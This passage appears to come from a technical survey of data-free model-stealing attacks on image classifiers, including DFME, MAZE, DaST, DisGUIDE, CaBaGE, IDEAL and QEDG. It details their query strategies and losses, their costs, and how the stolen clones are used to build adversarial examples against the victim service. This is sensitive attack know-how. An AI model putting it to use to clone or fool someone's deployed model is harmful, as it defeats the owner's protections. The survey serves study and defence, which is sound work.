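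Truong and colleagues also tested whether such faint signals matter. They estimated the gradient using one direction and reversed the estimate at random half the time. The updates kept their size and randomness but no longer favoured disagreement on average. The clone's accuracy on CIFAR-10 never rose above 20%, compared with 88.1% for the normal attack. This result fits Fang and colleagues' earlier claim that the teacher's gradient is indispensable early in distillation, although a very crude estimate of it is enough.

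### Why the measure of disagreement matters

Most earlier work on distillation measured disagreement by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two sets of probabilities,

$$L_{\mathrm{KL}}(x) = \sum_i V_i(x)\log\frac{V_i(x)}{S_i(x)}$$

The divergence is zero when the probabilities match, and when they are close, it is roughly proportional to the square of the gap between them. For example, if the clone gives two classes a probability of 0.5 each and the victim gives them 0.6 and 0.4, the divergence is 0.020. If the victim gives them 0.51 and 0.49 instead, the gap is ten times smaller, but the divergence is a hundred times smaller, at 0.0002. The slope of the divergence shrinks with the gap, so the generator gets less guidance as the clone improves.

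DFME uses the $\ell_1$ distance instead, which adds up the absolute differences between the logits $v_i$ of the victim and $s_i$ of the clone:

$$L_{\ell_1}(x) = \sum_i |v_i(x)-s_i(x)|$$

An absolute value has the same slope however small the gap is. In the two-class example, the distance falls from 0.405 to 0.040, in proportion to the gap. Working with logits also avoids the softmax, which always shrinks small changes in the scores, and does so severely when the victim is confident.

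Truong and colleagues acknowledge that the gradient of the $\ell_1$ distance also vanishes if the victim's and the clone's gradients become equal, because it contains the difference between them. They say they can't rigorously prove, without further assumptions, that the KL gradient vanishes faster. In their measurements, though, the KL gradient shrank markedly as the clone improved, while the $\ell_1$ gradient shrank more slowly. Replacing KL with $\ell_1$ raised the clone's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 76.7% to 88.1%.

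### Recovering the logits

The service returns probabilities, and DFME needs logits. Taking the logarithm of the softmax formula almost recovers them:

$$\log V_i = v_i - \log\sum_j e^{v_j}$$

so each log-probability equals the logit minus an offset that is the same for every class but varies from image to image. If the logits average zero, the mean of the log-probabilities is exactly minus this offset, and subtracting the mean removes it.

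For a cat, dog and fox classifier with logits 2.0, −0.5 and −1.5, the calculation goes as follows.

| | Cat | Dog | Fox | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Victim's logit (hidden) | 2.0 | −0.5 | −1.5 | 0 |
| Probability returned | 0.899 | 0.074 | 0.027 | |
| Log-probability | −0.106 | −2.606 | −3.606 | −2.106 |
| Log-probability minus mean | 2.0 | −0.5 | −1.5 | 0 |

If the logits had been 3.0, 0.5 and −0.5, the probabilities would have been the same, and the method would again have returned 2.0, −0.5 and −1.5. No method can tell these cases apart from the probabilities alone, because adding the same amount to every logit doesn't change the softmax output. Truong and colleagues checked three architectures and found that the mean logit was within about 0.00002 of zero, so the recovered logits were within about 0.00002 of the true ones. Uncorrected log-probabilities were off by about 4 to 5, which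 is more than the typical size of the logits.

The near-zero mean of the logits probably comes from classifier training. Cross-entropy training changes the last layer's weights by amounts that cancel out across the classes, and weight decay, a common setting that steadily shrinks all weights, gradually removes any imbalance in the random starting weights. The clone doesn't strictly need the true logits, because matching the mean-corrected values gives it the same probabilities as the victim, whatever the victim's real mean was.

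A comparison of three versions of the attack shows how much the correction contributes.

| Disagreement measured by | CIFAR-10, 20 million queries | SVHN, 2 million queries |
|---|---|---|
| $\ell_1$ on recovered logits (DFME) | 88.1% | 95.2% |
| KL on probabilities | 76.7% | 84.7% |
| $\ell_1$ on uncorrected log-probabilities | 73.2% | 94.4% |

On CIFAR-10, the $\ell_1$ distance without the correction did worse than KL, so the 11-point gain came from the distance and the correction together. The uncorrected distance may have done worse because generator training could increase the apparent disagreement just by changing the offset, which has no effect on the victim's probabilities.

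Both gradient estimation and logit recovery need precise probabilities. A step of 0.001 may change a probability only in the fourth decimal place, and a probability rounded to zero has no logarithm.

### What DFME achieved

In these tests, the victim was a ResNet-34, the clone was a ResNet-18, and the generator was a small network with three convolutional layers. On SVHN, the clone reached 95.2% accuracy, compared with the victim's 96.2%. On CIFAR-10, it reached 88.1%, or 0.92 of the victim's 95.5%, and another ten million queries raised it to 89.9%.

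The generator mattered much more on CIFAR-10 than on SVHN. On SVHN, a clone trained on random noise alone had reached 84.1%, so the generator added about 11 points, and almost nothing with the KL loss. On CIFAR-10, the clone had learned nothing from noise, so almost all of the 88.1% depended on the generator. The images the generator made near the end of the CIFAR-10 attack looked nothing like the training data.

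Real photographs still worked much better as queries. Truong and colleagues had made a clone with 93.5% accuracy using at most 50,000 distinct images from CIFAR-100, whereas DFME used 400 times as many images and got a worse result. At the commercial prices that Orekondy and colleagues quote, the CIFAR-10 attack would cost $20,000 to $40,000. On their project page, Truong and colleagues therefore consider the attack a bigger threat to models that run on customers' own devices, where extra queries usually cost nothing.

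The results also depend on the set-up. When Nguyen and colleagues ran DFME without assuming that the attacker knows the range of the victim's input values, the CIFAR-10 clone reached only 59.09% with 30 million queries.

### DaST: a branch for every class

Neither the KL divergence nor the $\ell_1$ distance gives the generator any reason to cover all the classes. If it finds plenty of disagreement between cats and dogs, it can neglect lorries. Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *DaST*, designed their generator around this problem. It has a separate branch for each of the $N$ classes, followed by layers common to all the branches. To make an image, the program picks a class $n$ at random and feeds the noise through branch $n$. The generator then minimises

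$$L_G = e^{-d(V,S)} + 0.2\;\mathrm{CE}\big(S(G(z,n)),\,n\big)$$

where $d(V,S)$ is the disagreement between victim and clone. The exponential gets smaller as the disagreement grows. The second term, the label-control loss, is the cross-entropy between the clone's answer and the intended class $n$, so it rewards branch $n$ for producing images that the clone assigns to class $n$.

Ideally the victim would determine whether an image belongs to class $n$, but that would again require the victim's gradient. Zhou and colleagues use the clone instead, reasoning that its outputs approach the victim's during training. This works only if the clone comes to match the victim closely. A poor clone may classify an image as a lorry when the victim would assign it to another class, and then the branches no longer guarantee a balanced set of labels.

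DaST has no procedure for estimating the victim's gradient in the disagreement term either, so the generator can learn only how changes to an image affect the clone's output, and it treats the victim's output as fixed. For example, it might alter an image so that the clone's label changes from cat to dog. If the victim's label also changes to dog, the altered image produces no disagreement.

With soft labels, the clone reached 97.82% accuracy on MNIST but only 25.15% on CIFAR-10, where guessing gives 10%. MNIST is an easy test, since Micaelli and Storkey's student had reached 90% on it by matching a teacher's outputs on noise. The stopping rule in the published algorithm uses the clone's accuracy, which an attacker without real images can't measure.

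Zhou and colleagues, however, wanted a clone for making adversarial examples, and even their 25%-accurate clone, a ResNet-50, was useful for that. They altered CIFAR-10 test images in many small steps along the clone's gradient, and the victim, a VGG-16, misclassified 59.71% of the altered images. When they used a ResNet-50 trained on the real data instead, the victim misclassified 59.18%, though the alterations were about 15% smaller. The rate rose to 93.13% when the clone was a VGG-13, which is from the same family as the victim. They also tried DaST on a digit classifier hosted on Microsoft's Azure cloud.

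Later measurements support this. In *Dual Student Networks for Data-Free Model Stealing*, Beetham, Kardan and colleagues (2023) attacked a CIFAR-10 victim with adversarial examples that changed each pixel by at most 3 out of 255 brightness levels. Examples built on a DFME clone fooled the victim 83.59% of the time, compared with 55.01% for those built on a network trained on the real data and 96.78% for those built with the victim's own gradients. Beetham and colleagues attribute the clone's advantage over the network trained on real data to its millions of queries, which bring its gradients closer to the victim's. A data-free clone can therefore be more useful for fooling the victim than a more accurate classifier trained independently.

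### MAZE: gradient estimation with replay

*MAZE* (Kariyappa, Prakash and Qureshi, 2021) presents an attack developed at about the same time as DFME and with the same basic method. The generator learns to produce images on which the clone and the victim disagree, while the clone learns to match the victim. Forward differences estimate the gradient at the image. Unlike DFME, MAZE measures disagreement by KL divergence, uses ten random directions to estimate the gradient, and adds experience replay, in which the clone trains again on earlier images and the victim's stored outputs for them.

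As the generator moves on to new kinds of images, the clone tends to forget what it learned from the old ones. Replay counteracts this by training the clone again on stored answers, which requires no new queries. Each round of MAZE has one generator update, five clone updates on new images and ten on stored ones, in batches of 128. The generator update takes 11 queries per image and each clone update on new images takes one, so a round uses $128\times(11+5)=2{,}048$ queries.

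Besides SVHN and CIFAR-10, the tests used FashionMNIST, which has the format of MNIST but shows clothing, and GTSRB, which consists of photographs of German traffic signs. The budget was 5 million queries for FashionMNIST and SVHN and 30 million for CIFAR-10 and GTSRB. For comparison, Kariyappa and colleagues also cloned each victim with noise and with public images from another dataset, the latter following Orekondy and colleagues' Knockoff Nets.

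| Victim's dataset | Victim | MAZE | Public images | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FashionMNIST | 91.04% | 81.9% | 47.26% | 62.91% |
| SVHN | 95.25% | 93.85% | 92.77% | 51.86% |
| GTSRB | 97.43% | 88.31% | 89.86% | 38.38% |
| CIFAR-10 | 92.26% | 89.85% | 82.56% | 10.17% |

MAZE outperformed public images on three of four datasets, but the public-image baselines were not always strong. For FashionMNIST, the public images were handwritten digits. For CIFAR-10, they came from CIFAR-100 and produced a clone with 0.89 of the victim's accuracy, whereas Truong and colleagues reached 0.98 with the same source, slightly better than MAZE's 0.97. On the fourth dataset, traffic signs, CIFAR-10 images did better than MAZE's 30 million synthetic images.

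The results for noise queries are another reason to avoid comparing figures across papers. On SVHN, Kariyappa and colleagues used noise to train a clone that reached 51.86% accuracy, while Truong and colleagues' clone reached 84.1%. Kariyappa and colleagues drew their noise from an Ising model, a physics model in which neighbouring points tend to match, whereas Truong and colleagues drew every pixel independently.

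MAZE reached 89.85% on CIFAR-10 with KL divergence, nearly matching the 89.9% that DFME reached with the $\ell_1$ distance and the same 30 million queries. This is hard to reconcile with the case against KL divergence, but the victims and clones differed, and replay may have made up for a weaker loss. Truong and colleagues reached only 45.6% when they tried to reproduce MAZE. Their comparison of the two losses within a single program is better evidence about the loss than any comparison between the papers.

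Kariyappa and colleagues also tested how much a small amount of real data helps. They gave the attacker 100 images from the victim's training set, about 0.2% of it, and added a GAN-style term that rewards the generator for producing similar images. This term requires no additional queries. The clones reached 0.97 to 1.0 times the victim's accuracy on all four datasets, and they matched the data-free attack with between 2 and 24 times fewer queries. Although this version is no longer data-free, the result suggests that the data-free attacker uses many of its queries to find the right region of the input space.

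### How far later attacks have moved the results

The early results on ten classes did not carry over to a hundred. When Beetham and colleagues ran DFME against a CIFAR-100 victim with 77.99% accuracy, the clone reached only 26.46% with 20 million queries. They blame the loss, which has no term that spreads the synthetic images over the classes. DaST had tried to solve this problem with its branches.

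Soft-label attacks have since closed most of the gap. *CaBaGE* (Rosenthal, Liang and colleagues, 2024) compares its attack with DisGUIDE, an earlier attack by Rosenthal.

| Attack | CIFAR-10 clone | CIFAR-100 clone | Query budgets |
|---|---|---|---|
| DFME | 88.10% | 26.46% | 20 million each |
| Beetham and colleagues | 91.34% | 45.32% | 20 million each |
| DisGUIDE | 94.02% | 69.47% | 20 and 10 million |
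| CaBaGE | 94.36% | 75.96% | 20 and 10 million |

CaBaGE's CIFAR-100 clone reached 98% of the victim's accuracy, which was 77.52%. CaBaGE also matched DisGUIDE's final CIFAR-100 result with 2.43 million queries instead of 10 million. The reduction was smaller on CIFAR-10, from 20 million queries to 16.04 million.

All three later attacks drop gradient estimation and train the generator on the disagreement between two clones, whose gradients the attacker can compute exactly. This frees the two in every seven queries that DFME used to train the generator. CaBaGE also makes heavier use of replay than MAZE. It stores up to a million images with the victim's answers, discards the easy ones first, and trains on twelve stored batches for every new one. To cover all the classes, it adds a loss term that favours a balanced mix of predicted classes, and it sends the victim a balanced set of images.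 It keeps DFME's logit recovery but uses squared differences instead of absolute ones.

Image-level gradient estimation is also used for purposes other than model stealing. *Data-Free Black-Box Federated Learning via Zeroth-Order Gradient Estimation* (2025) uses it to train a generator from the outputs of models on many users' devices, so users do not have to share their models. *ZOPGA-KD* (2026) applies zeroth-order estimation to distillation from a teacher with hidden weights.

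## Laboratory experiments in which the service returns only a label

An owner can severely impair gradient estimation by returning only the most likely class. Suppose the victim model gives a picture a cat probability of 0.7000, and a step of 0.001 in a random direction raises it to 0.7003. With soft labels, the attacker can calculate the slope from the two probabilities. With hard labels, both answers are "cat", so the estimated slope is zero, as it is for almost every image. For the few images where the step crosses a decision boundary, the predicted class changes. If the attacker writes each answer as a list with a 1 for the predicted class and 0 for the rest, two entries change by a full unit, and dividing by 0.001 gives a slope in the thousands.

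Beetham and colleagues ran DFME in this label-only setting with 20 million queries. On CIFAR-10, the clone's accuracy fell from 88.10% to 56.35%. It rose to 68.40% when they replaced cross-entropy with a multi-margin loss, which only requires the correct class to outscore the others by a fixed margin. On CIFAR-100, the clone's accuracy fell from 26.46% to 6.91%.

One workaround is to rebuild the soft label from many hard ones. ZSDB3KD, a 2021 attack, measures how much an image must change before the victim assigns it a different label, and treats a short distance to another class as a high probability for that class. Zhang, Chen and Lyu (2022), in *IDEAL*, estimate that the method needs about 1,000 queries for a single MNIST image. Sanyal, Addepalli and Babu (2022), in *Towards Data-Free Model Stealing in a Hard Label Setting*, put the total at 4 billion queries for a CIFAR-10 clone with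 50.18% accuracy. At the prices Orekondy and colleagues quote, that clone would cost at least four million dollars.

Like DaST, later attacks train the generator using the clone's gradient instead of the victim's, so they need only the victim's labels for the generated images. The generator's objective is hard to choose because the clone initially contains no information about the victim.

### Balanced classes and drawn shapes

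With hard labels, if the generator never produces an image that the victim calls a lorry, the clone can't learn what a lorry is. Sanyal and colleagues therefore built their attack, DFMS-HL, around a class-diversity loss:

$$L_{\mathrm{div}} = \sum_{j=1}^{K} \alpha_j \log \alpha_j$$

Here $\alpha_j$ is the average probability that the clone gives to class $j$ over a batch of images. With ten classes, the loss is 0 if the clone confidently puts the whole batch in one class and −2.30 if the average probabilities are equal across classes. Minimising the loss pushes the generator to produce batches balanced across classes. In the paper's tests on CIFAR-10, the loss raised the clone's accuracy by about six percentage points, and without it the victim's labels were heavily skewed towards some classes.

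The loss is also low when the clone is completely undecided about every image, because the average is still even. DFMS-HL therefore uses an ordinary GAN to keep the images informative. The discriminator compares the generator's output with example pictures, which can be unrelated photographs or pictures drawn by a program. For the second option, Sanyal and colleagues generated 50,000 images of triangles, rectangles, ellipses and circles of random sizes on plain backgrounds. They also generated crowded versions with up to 100 small shapes to imitate texture.

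Beetham and colleagues object that this attack is no longer truly data-free, as do Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2023) in *Data-Free Hard-Label Robustness Stealing Attack*. It meets the definition used here, because anyone can draw such shapes without owning a photograph. But the shapes contain information that a generator starting from noise lacks, namely that pictures tend to show objects with edges against a background.

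With the shapes and about 8 million queries, a ResNet-18 clone reached 84.51% accuracy on CIFAR-10, against the victim's 95.59%. A soft-label version, DFMS-SL, reached 91.24% with 20 million queries. Sanyal and colleagues also tried real photographs as the examples. Celebrity faces and house numbers gave 85.82% and 84.83%, hardly better than the shapes, while pictures from 40 unrelated classes of CIFAR-100 gave 92.06%. The shapes seem to be nearly enough for ten classes but far from enough for a hundred, since on a CIFAR-100 victim with 78.52% accuracy they gave only 43.56%, while CIFAR-10 photographs gave 72.83%.

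### Two clones that disagree

Nothing in DFMS-HL rewards the generator for finding the clone's mistakes. With hard labels the attacker can't easily look for them, because the generator would need to know how the victim's answer changes with the image. The Dual Student attack by Beetham and colleagues trains a second clone, $S_2$, on the same images and labels as the first, and has the generator look for images on which the clones differ. The justification is the triangle inequality:

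$$\|S_1(x)-S_2(x)\| \;\le\; \|S_1(x)-V(x)\| + \|S_2(x)-V(x)\|$$

If the clones' outputs are 0.6 apart, at least one of them is 0.3 or more away from the victim's. Likewise, if the clones predict different classes, at least one of them disagrees with the victim. Training the second clone takes more computation but no extra queries, because both clones train on the same answers from the victim.

The guarantee does not cover inputs on which both clones make the same mistake. The clones' disagreement on those inputs is zero, so training does not push the generator toward them. Some shared mistakes are likely because the clones learn from identical data, even though they start from different random weights.

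Beetham and colleagues used 2 million queries for each of the four easier datasets and 20 million for each of the CIFAR sets.

| Victim's dataset | Victim | Dual Student, soft labels | Dual Student, hard labels | DFME, hard labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.66% | 99.36% | 99.25% | 97.85% |
| SVHN | 96.20% | 95.72% | 95.43% | 93.87% |
| GTSRB | 97.21% | 96.40% | 93.20% | 85.69% |
| FashionMNIST | 93.84% | 91.17% | 80.53% | 48.91% |
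| CIFAR-10 | 95.5% | 91.34% | 78.72% | 68.40% |
| CIFAR-100 | 77.99% | 45.32% | 9.77% | 6.91% |

Hiding the probabilities hardly protects the two classifiers trained on digits, even against DFME. That fits the earlier finding that a clone can learn most of SVHN from pure noise, so the generator adds little. DFME collapses on CIFAR-100, probably because it has no term for class balance. DFMS-HL, which has one, reached 35.78% against the same victim.

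The two ideas can also work in sequence. Beetham and colleagues paired a finished DFMS-HL clone with an untrained one and continued training for another million queries. The DFMS-HL clone's accuracy rose from 79.61% to 85.06% on CIFAR-10, but by less than a percentage point on CIFAR-100.

Hard labels also make the clone less useful for building adversarial examples. In the transfer test described earlier, examples built on the soft-label Dual Student clone fooled the CIFAR-10 victim 91.04% of the time. The rate was 62.21% for the hard-label clone, not far above the 55.01% for a network trained independently on the real data. The hard-label DFMS-HL clone did better, at 72.40%, though its accuracy was almost the same as Dual Student's.

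Rosenthal, Enouen and colleagues (2023), in *DisGUIDE*, combined disagreement between two clones with the class-diversity loss and with replay of stored answers. Their generator minimises

$$L_G = -\frac{1}{NK}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \operatorname{sd}\big(S_1(x_i)_k,\,S_2(x_i)_k\big) + \lambda L_{\mathrm{div}}$$

where sd is the standard deviation of the probabilities that the clones give to class $k$ for image $x_i$. With two clones this is just half their difference, but the formula also allows more than two. The final stolen model is the average of both clones.

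With hard labels, DisGUIDE reached 87.93% accuracy on CIFAR-10 after 8 million queries and 58.72% on CIFAR-100 after 10 million. It matched DFMS-HL's accuracy with half as many queries on CIFAR-10 and about 39% as many on CIFAR-100, and it didn't need the drawn shapes. DisGUIDE and Dual Student also handle soft labels, with only a change in the clones' loss.

### Eight generators and an unknown number of classes

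Most label-only experiments assume that the attacker knows how many classes there are, although a hard label, unlike a soft one, doesn't show this. Beetham and colleagues dropped this assumption in a test on CIFAR-10, adding an output to the clone each time the victim returned a new class. They reached 74.95%, compared with 78.72% when the number of classes was known. Rosenthal and colleagues did the same in all their hard-label tests of CaBaGE, so their results rely on weaker assumptions than those of the attacks they compare it with.

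CaBaGE builds on DisGUIDE but uses eight generators, each of which makes an eighth of every batch. The class-diversity loss applies to the whole batch, so if one generator produces too many birds, the others can make up for it. The generators then produce 1,000 candidate images, and the attacker sends 250 of them. To choose these, the program groups the candidates by the class the clones predict and takes an equal number from each class, starting with the images on which the clones disagree most. If a class has too few candidates, the program fills half the gap with the remaining images on which the clones disagree most and the other half at random. The program also stores old answers separately for each class, so that replay is balanced too.

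With the same budgets as DisGUIDE, CaBaGE reached 89.28% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 64.45% on CIFAR-100. It matched DisGUIDE's accuracy after 6.32 million queries on CIFAR-10 and 6.07 million (± 1.81 million) on CIFAR-100.

Rosenthal and colleagues ran each version of the attack nine times in 13 small-budget settings, which is more repetition than most papers in this field offer. CaBaGE significantly outperformed a version of DisGUIDE with equal replay in ten settings and did worse in one. They conclude that all three additions help, and the results support this for the balanced store and the eight generators, which together raised accuracy against a CIFAR-10 victim from 26.25% to 35.66%. The evidence for selecting the queries is weaker. It lowered average accuracy in six of the 13 settings, including the CIFAR-10 setting above, where accuracy fell from 35.66% to 33.23%. Most of these differences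 are within the margins of error.

### IDEAL and its query count

Eight million queries would cost $8,000 to $16,000 at the prices quoted earlier, and a client who sends that many is easy to notice. Zhang and colleagues designed IDEAL for budgets of 25,000 to 2 million queries. In each round, the attacker starts the generator from fresh weights, which prevents it from converging on one kind of image. The attacker then assigns random classes to a batch of 250 codes and trains the generator for five steps to produce images that the clone confidently puts in those classes. Fewer steps produce poor images, and many more produce images that suit only the current clone. The loss also includes a balance term like that of DFMS-HL. After training, the victim labels the images and the clone learns from the labels.

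IDEAL's clones reached a reported accuracy of 96.32% on MNIST with 25,000 queries and 68.82% on CIFAR-10 with 250,000. On CIFAR-10, accuracy fell to 55.32% without the restarts and to 62.68% without the balance term. Without the confidence term, the clone was barely better than chance. If the query counts are right, IDEAL reached about four fifths of DFMS-HL's accuracy on CIFAR-10 with a thirtieth of the queries.

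The reported query counts were too low. Rosenthal and colleagues read the published code and found that it sends the victim flipped copies of its images without counting them. For the CIFAR sets, it also shifts each image at random by up to four pixels in each direction. That gives nine horizontal positions, nine vertical positions and two orientations, so one counted query can represent up to $9\times9\times2=162$ real ones. The nominal 250,000 queries could have been up to 40 million.

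When Rosenthal and colleagues removed the alterations, IDEAL reached 20.40% on CIFAR-10 and 86.40% on MNIST, each in a single run. This correction may be slightly too harsh, because it deprives the clone of varied training images as well as extra labels, and an attacker could train on flipped copies without querying the victim again. But no plausible adjustment for this would restore the original claim.

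### Querying where the clone is undecided

IDEAL queries the victim with images that the clone classifies confidently, so the attacker learns little from the victim's labels once the clone is reasonably good. The attacker could instead query images near the clone's decision boundaries.

Yuan and colleagues used this approach to steal robustness as well as accuracy. Their victim had undergone adversarial training, which uses correctly labeled adversarial examples to make a model harder to fool. This training takes much more computation, so a clone that inherits the robustness is worth more. Their attack, DFHL-RS, uses only hard labels. It alters each stored synthetic image in small steps that raise the entropy, or uncertainty, of the clone's prediction, then queries the victim for a label.

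An earlier method instead moved each image towards equal probabilities for all classes. Yuan and colleagues argue that this drives the images to the region where all the classes meet and leaves most of the boundary unexplored. In a two-dimensional example with four classes, the earlier method gathered the points where all four met, while their method spread them along the boundaries.

The mathematics doesn't quite support their explanation. As they write it, the earlier method minimises the KL divergence between the clone's prediction $p$ and the uniform distribution $u$ over $K$ classes, and

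$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,u) = \sum_k p_k\log\frac{p_k}{1/K} = \log K - H(p)$$

where $H(p)$ is the entropy. Minimising one is therefore the same as maximising the other, and both have their optimum at the junction. The difference in the pictures would make sense if the program computed the divergence in the opposite order, which heavily penalises any class with a probability near zero. Yuan and colleagues also removed a limit on how far each image could move, and their own tests show that this mattered more for robustness. Restoring the limit lowered accuracy on adversarial examples from 18.98% to 15.90%, while restoring the old target lowered it only to 18.26%.

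The attack worked well on CIFAR-10. The clone correctly classified 77.86% of ordinary test images, 4.71 percentage points below the victim. On images altered by AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks, it was correct 39.51% of the time, 8.40 points below the victim.

All these methods use the clone to locate the service's decision boundary, but early in the attack the clone's own boundary is a poor guide. *SCME* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) avoids this problem by blending pairs of synthetic images pixel by pixel, on the assumption that a mixture of two classes lies between them. It also trains the generator to produce images that differ from one another in the clone's internal features. SCME accepts soft or hard labels, and its experiments measured only whether adversarial examples transfer from the clone to the service.

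With 100,000 queries against a CIFAR-10 victim, about 91% of SCME's examples caused some mistake, whether the victim returned soft or hard labels. When the examples had to produce a particular wrong class, at most 17% succeeded. The clone had apparently learned which alterations disturb the victim, but little about where the victim's individual class boundaries lie. Beetham and colleagues had found a large difference between soft and hard labels, but their test was stricter because it allowed alterations less than half as large.

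### QEDG: spreading the queries along the boundary

Pei and colleagues designed QEDG for the smallest budgets in this group, from 5,000 to 200,000 hard labels. Each synthetic image has an assigned class, as in IDEAL, and the generator minimises

$$L_G = L_{\mathrm{clf}} + 5\,L_{\mathrm{harm}} + 0.7\,L_{\mathrm{div}}$$

The classification loss $L_{\mathrm{clf}}$ rewards images that the clone puts in the assigned class. The harmony loss $L_{\mathrm{harm}}$ is the boundary loss, defined as the variance of the clone's $K$ class probabilities, averaged over the images. It is small when the clone is undecided. The diversity loss $L_{\mathrm{div}}$ rewards dissimilarity between images, based on the cosine of the angle between two images treated as lists of numbers. The class-diversity loss of DFMS-HL instead balances the classes, and doesn't penalize identical images within a class, such as cats.

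With ten classes, the variance of the clone's class probabilities is 0.09 if it is certain of one class, 0.04 if it is split evenly between two, and 0 if it gives all ten the same probability. An image on the boundary between cat and dog can therefore still lower the boundary loss by moving towards the junction of all ten classes. Used alone, this loss would concentrate the queries there and leave the boundary between any two classes largely unexplored. Pei and colleagues added the diversity loss to counter this.

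The third component is an augmentation that needs no queries. When the clone and victim give an image the same label, the attacker flips or rotates the image and trains the clone on the altered copy with that label. This provides some of the benefit of IDEAL's uncounted queries without querying the victim again, but the copy's label may occasionally be wrong. Images they label differently stay unaltered and count five times as much in the clone's training. The program stores every image with its label and keeps reusing them.

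Pei and colleagues report consistency as well as accuracy. They measure consistency with Cohen's kappa, which measures how often two classifiers agree and corrects for the agreement expected by chance.

| Victim's dataset | Queries | Clone accuracy | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 5,000 | 80.24% | 78.03% |
| FashionMNIST | 5,000 | 54.95% | 50.86% |
| SVHN | 30,000 | 66.58% | 62.35% |
| CIFAR-10 | 30,000 | 43.86% | 39.45% |
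| CIFAR-100 | 200,000 | 22.32% | 23.60% |

In the same comparison, the best competing attack on CIFAR-10, DFTA, reached 39.45% with 50,000 queries. Older attacks did much worse, but they were not designed for these query budgets. Pei and colleagues then switched the three components on and off, again on CIFAR-10 with 30,000 queries.

| Losses added to the classification loss | Without augmentation | With augmentation |
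|---|---|---|
| Neither | not reported | 31.9% |
| Boundary loss only | 23.1% | 31.2% |
| Spreading loss only | 40.8% | 41.9% |
| Both | 38.8% | 43.8% |

The spreading loss raised accuracy by 10 to 16 points in every available comparison. The boundary loss, the paper's main idea, lowered accuracy in two of three comparisons and raised it by 1.9 points in the third. The table gives no margins of error, and in Rosenthal and colleagues' tests at small budgets the margins were often two points or more. The experiment is therefore good evidence for varied queries and weak evidence for boundary-seeking ones. The paper's theorem doesn't show whether either kind of query helps, because it concerns wrong answers from the victim, not the choice of images.

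### Near-copies at millions of queries, weak clones at thousands

The table below compares the results. Its small-budget rows for CaBaGE and IDEAL come from Rosenthal and colleagues' tests on ResNet-34 victims, with IDEAL's extra queries removed.

| Attack | CIFAR-10 clone (queries) | CIFAR-100 clone (queries) | Also uses soft labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaBaGE | 89.28% (8 million) | 64.45% (10 million) | yes |
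| DisGUIDE | 87.93% (8 million) | 58.72% (10 million) | yes |
| DFMS-HL, drawn shapes | 84.51% (8 million) | 43.56% (10 million) | yes, as DFMS-SL |
| Dual Student | 78.72% (20 million) | 9.77% (20 million) | yes |
| CaBaGE, small budget | 26.03% (250,000) | 43.75% (2 million) | yes |
| IDEAL, corrected | 20.40% (250,000) | 7.94% (2 million) | no |
| QEDG | 43.86% (30,000) | 22.32% (200,000) | no |

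With 8 million queries, CaBaGE's CIFAR-10 clone reaches 0.93 of the victim's accuracy. With tens or hundreds of thousands, no attack in the table produces a clone that classifies even half the test images correctly. QEDG outperforms CaBaGE at small budgets, but this doesn't show which method is better, because CaBaGE had to train a larger clone and wasn't given the number of classes.

QEDG's 30,000 queries would cost only $30 to $60, but the resulting clone is wrong more often than right, so it is little use to someone who wants a free classifier. Truong and colleagues had made a far more accurate clone with CIFAR-100 photographs, though they used soft labels. QEDG's clone is more useful to someone planning a further attack. Adversarial examples built on it in many small steps fooled the victim 78.64% of the time, but the alterations could reach 32 out of 255 brightness levels, which a person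 might well notice.

The clone learns little from each query partly because of the synthetic images, which Pei and colleagues concede have no semantic content. Rosenthal (2023), in a poster on *DisGUIDE*, likewise says that the images it generates don't resemble the victim's training data. The clone therefore has to infer how the victim classifies photographs from how it classifies patterns that look nothing like them.

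Returning only labels weakens an attack with millions of queries but doesn't stop it. In CaBaGE's tests on CIFAR-10, the clone agreed with the victim 97.32% of the time with soft labels and 90.98% with hard labels, although the soft-label attack had 20 million queries and the hard-label attack had 8 million. On CIFAR-100, where both attacks had 10 million queries, agreement was 89.56% with soft labels and 70.54% with hard labels.

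## Laboratory experiments with pre-trained image generators

An attacker who trains a generator from scratch spends the first queries on noise. One full round of DFME takes 1,792 queries, so after 2,000 queries the attacker has updated the generator only once. *DiMEx* calls this the "cold start" problem and notes that a monitoring system can easily spot the early burst of noise images.

The attacker can avoid the slow start by using a pre-trained generator. Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image diffusion model that anyone can download, can draw a recognisable cat before the attacker has queried the victim. The attacker then needs the victim's answers only to label images and to decide which images to make. The attacker can steer the generator by choosing either the text prompt or the latent code from which it builds the image.

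### Prompts made from class names

The simplest prompt names only the class. In *Explore the Vulnerability of Black Box Models via Diffusion Models*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used prompts such as "a photo of a tench" to generate 200,000 images per dataset, and shrank them to the victim's input size. They first trained the clone on these images, using the class in the prompt as the label, which required no queries to the victim. They then sent the victim a sample of the images spread evenly over the classes, and trained the clone further on the hard labels it returned.

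On CIFAR-10, the clone reached 80.6% accuracy before the first query, compared with 93.92% for the victim. After 200,000 queries it reached 87.86%, so the victim's answers added about seven points. How many queries that gain requires is unclear because the paper reports two different accuracies after 5,000 queries, 81.51% in its results table and 87% in its text. On CIFAR-100, the clone reached 45.5% with no queries and 60.51% with 150,000, compared with 79.89% for the victim.

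Shi and colleagues also skipped the first stage and trained a CIFAR-10 clone only on synthetic images that the victim had labelled. It reached 47.9% accuracy with 5,000 queries, so most of the full attack's accuracy at that budget came from the images the victim had not labelled. DFME's clone scored 10.51% with the same number of queries, but 5,000 queries cover fewer than three rounds of its training, so the comparison mainly confirms that DFME starts slowly.

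The generator's contribution is clearest at the smallest query budget. On ImageSquawk, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, the clone reached 73.64% accuracy with 30 hard labels, which together carry at most about 100 bits. With 30 soft labels, the reported accuracy was 83.6%. It is hard to see how the probabilities for 30 images could raise accuracy by ten points.

Training the clone longer on the synthetic images helps less when the goal is adversarial examples. Shi and colleagues found that the clone's accuracy kept rising with more training, but its transfer success rate peaked within the first five passes through the images and then declined. They advise stopping early if the attacker mainly wants to fool the victim.

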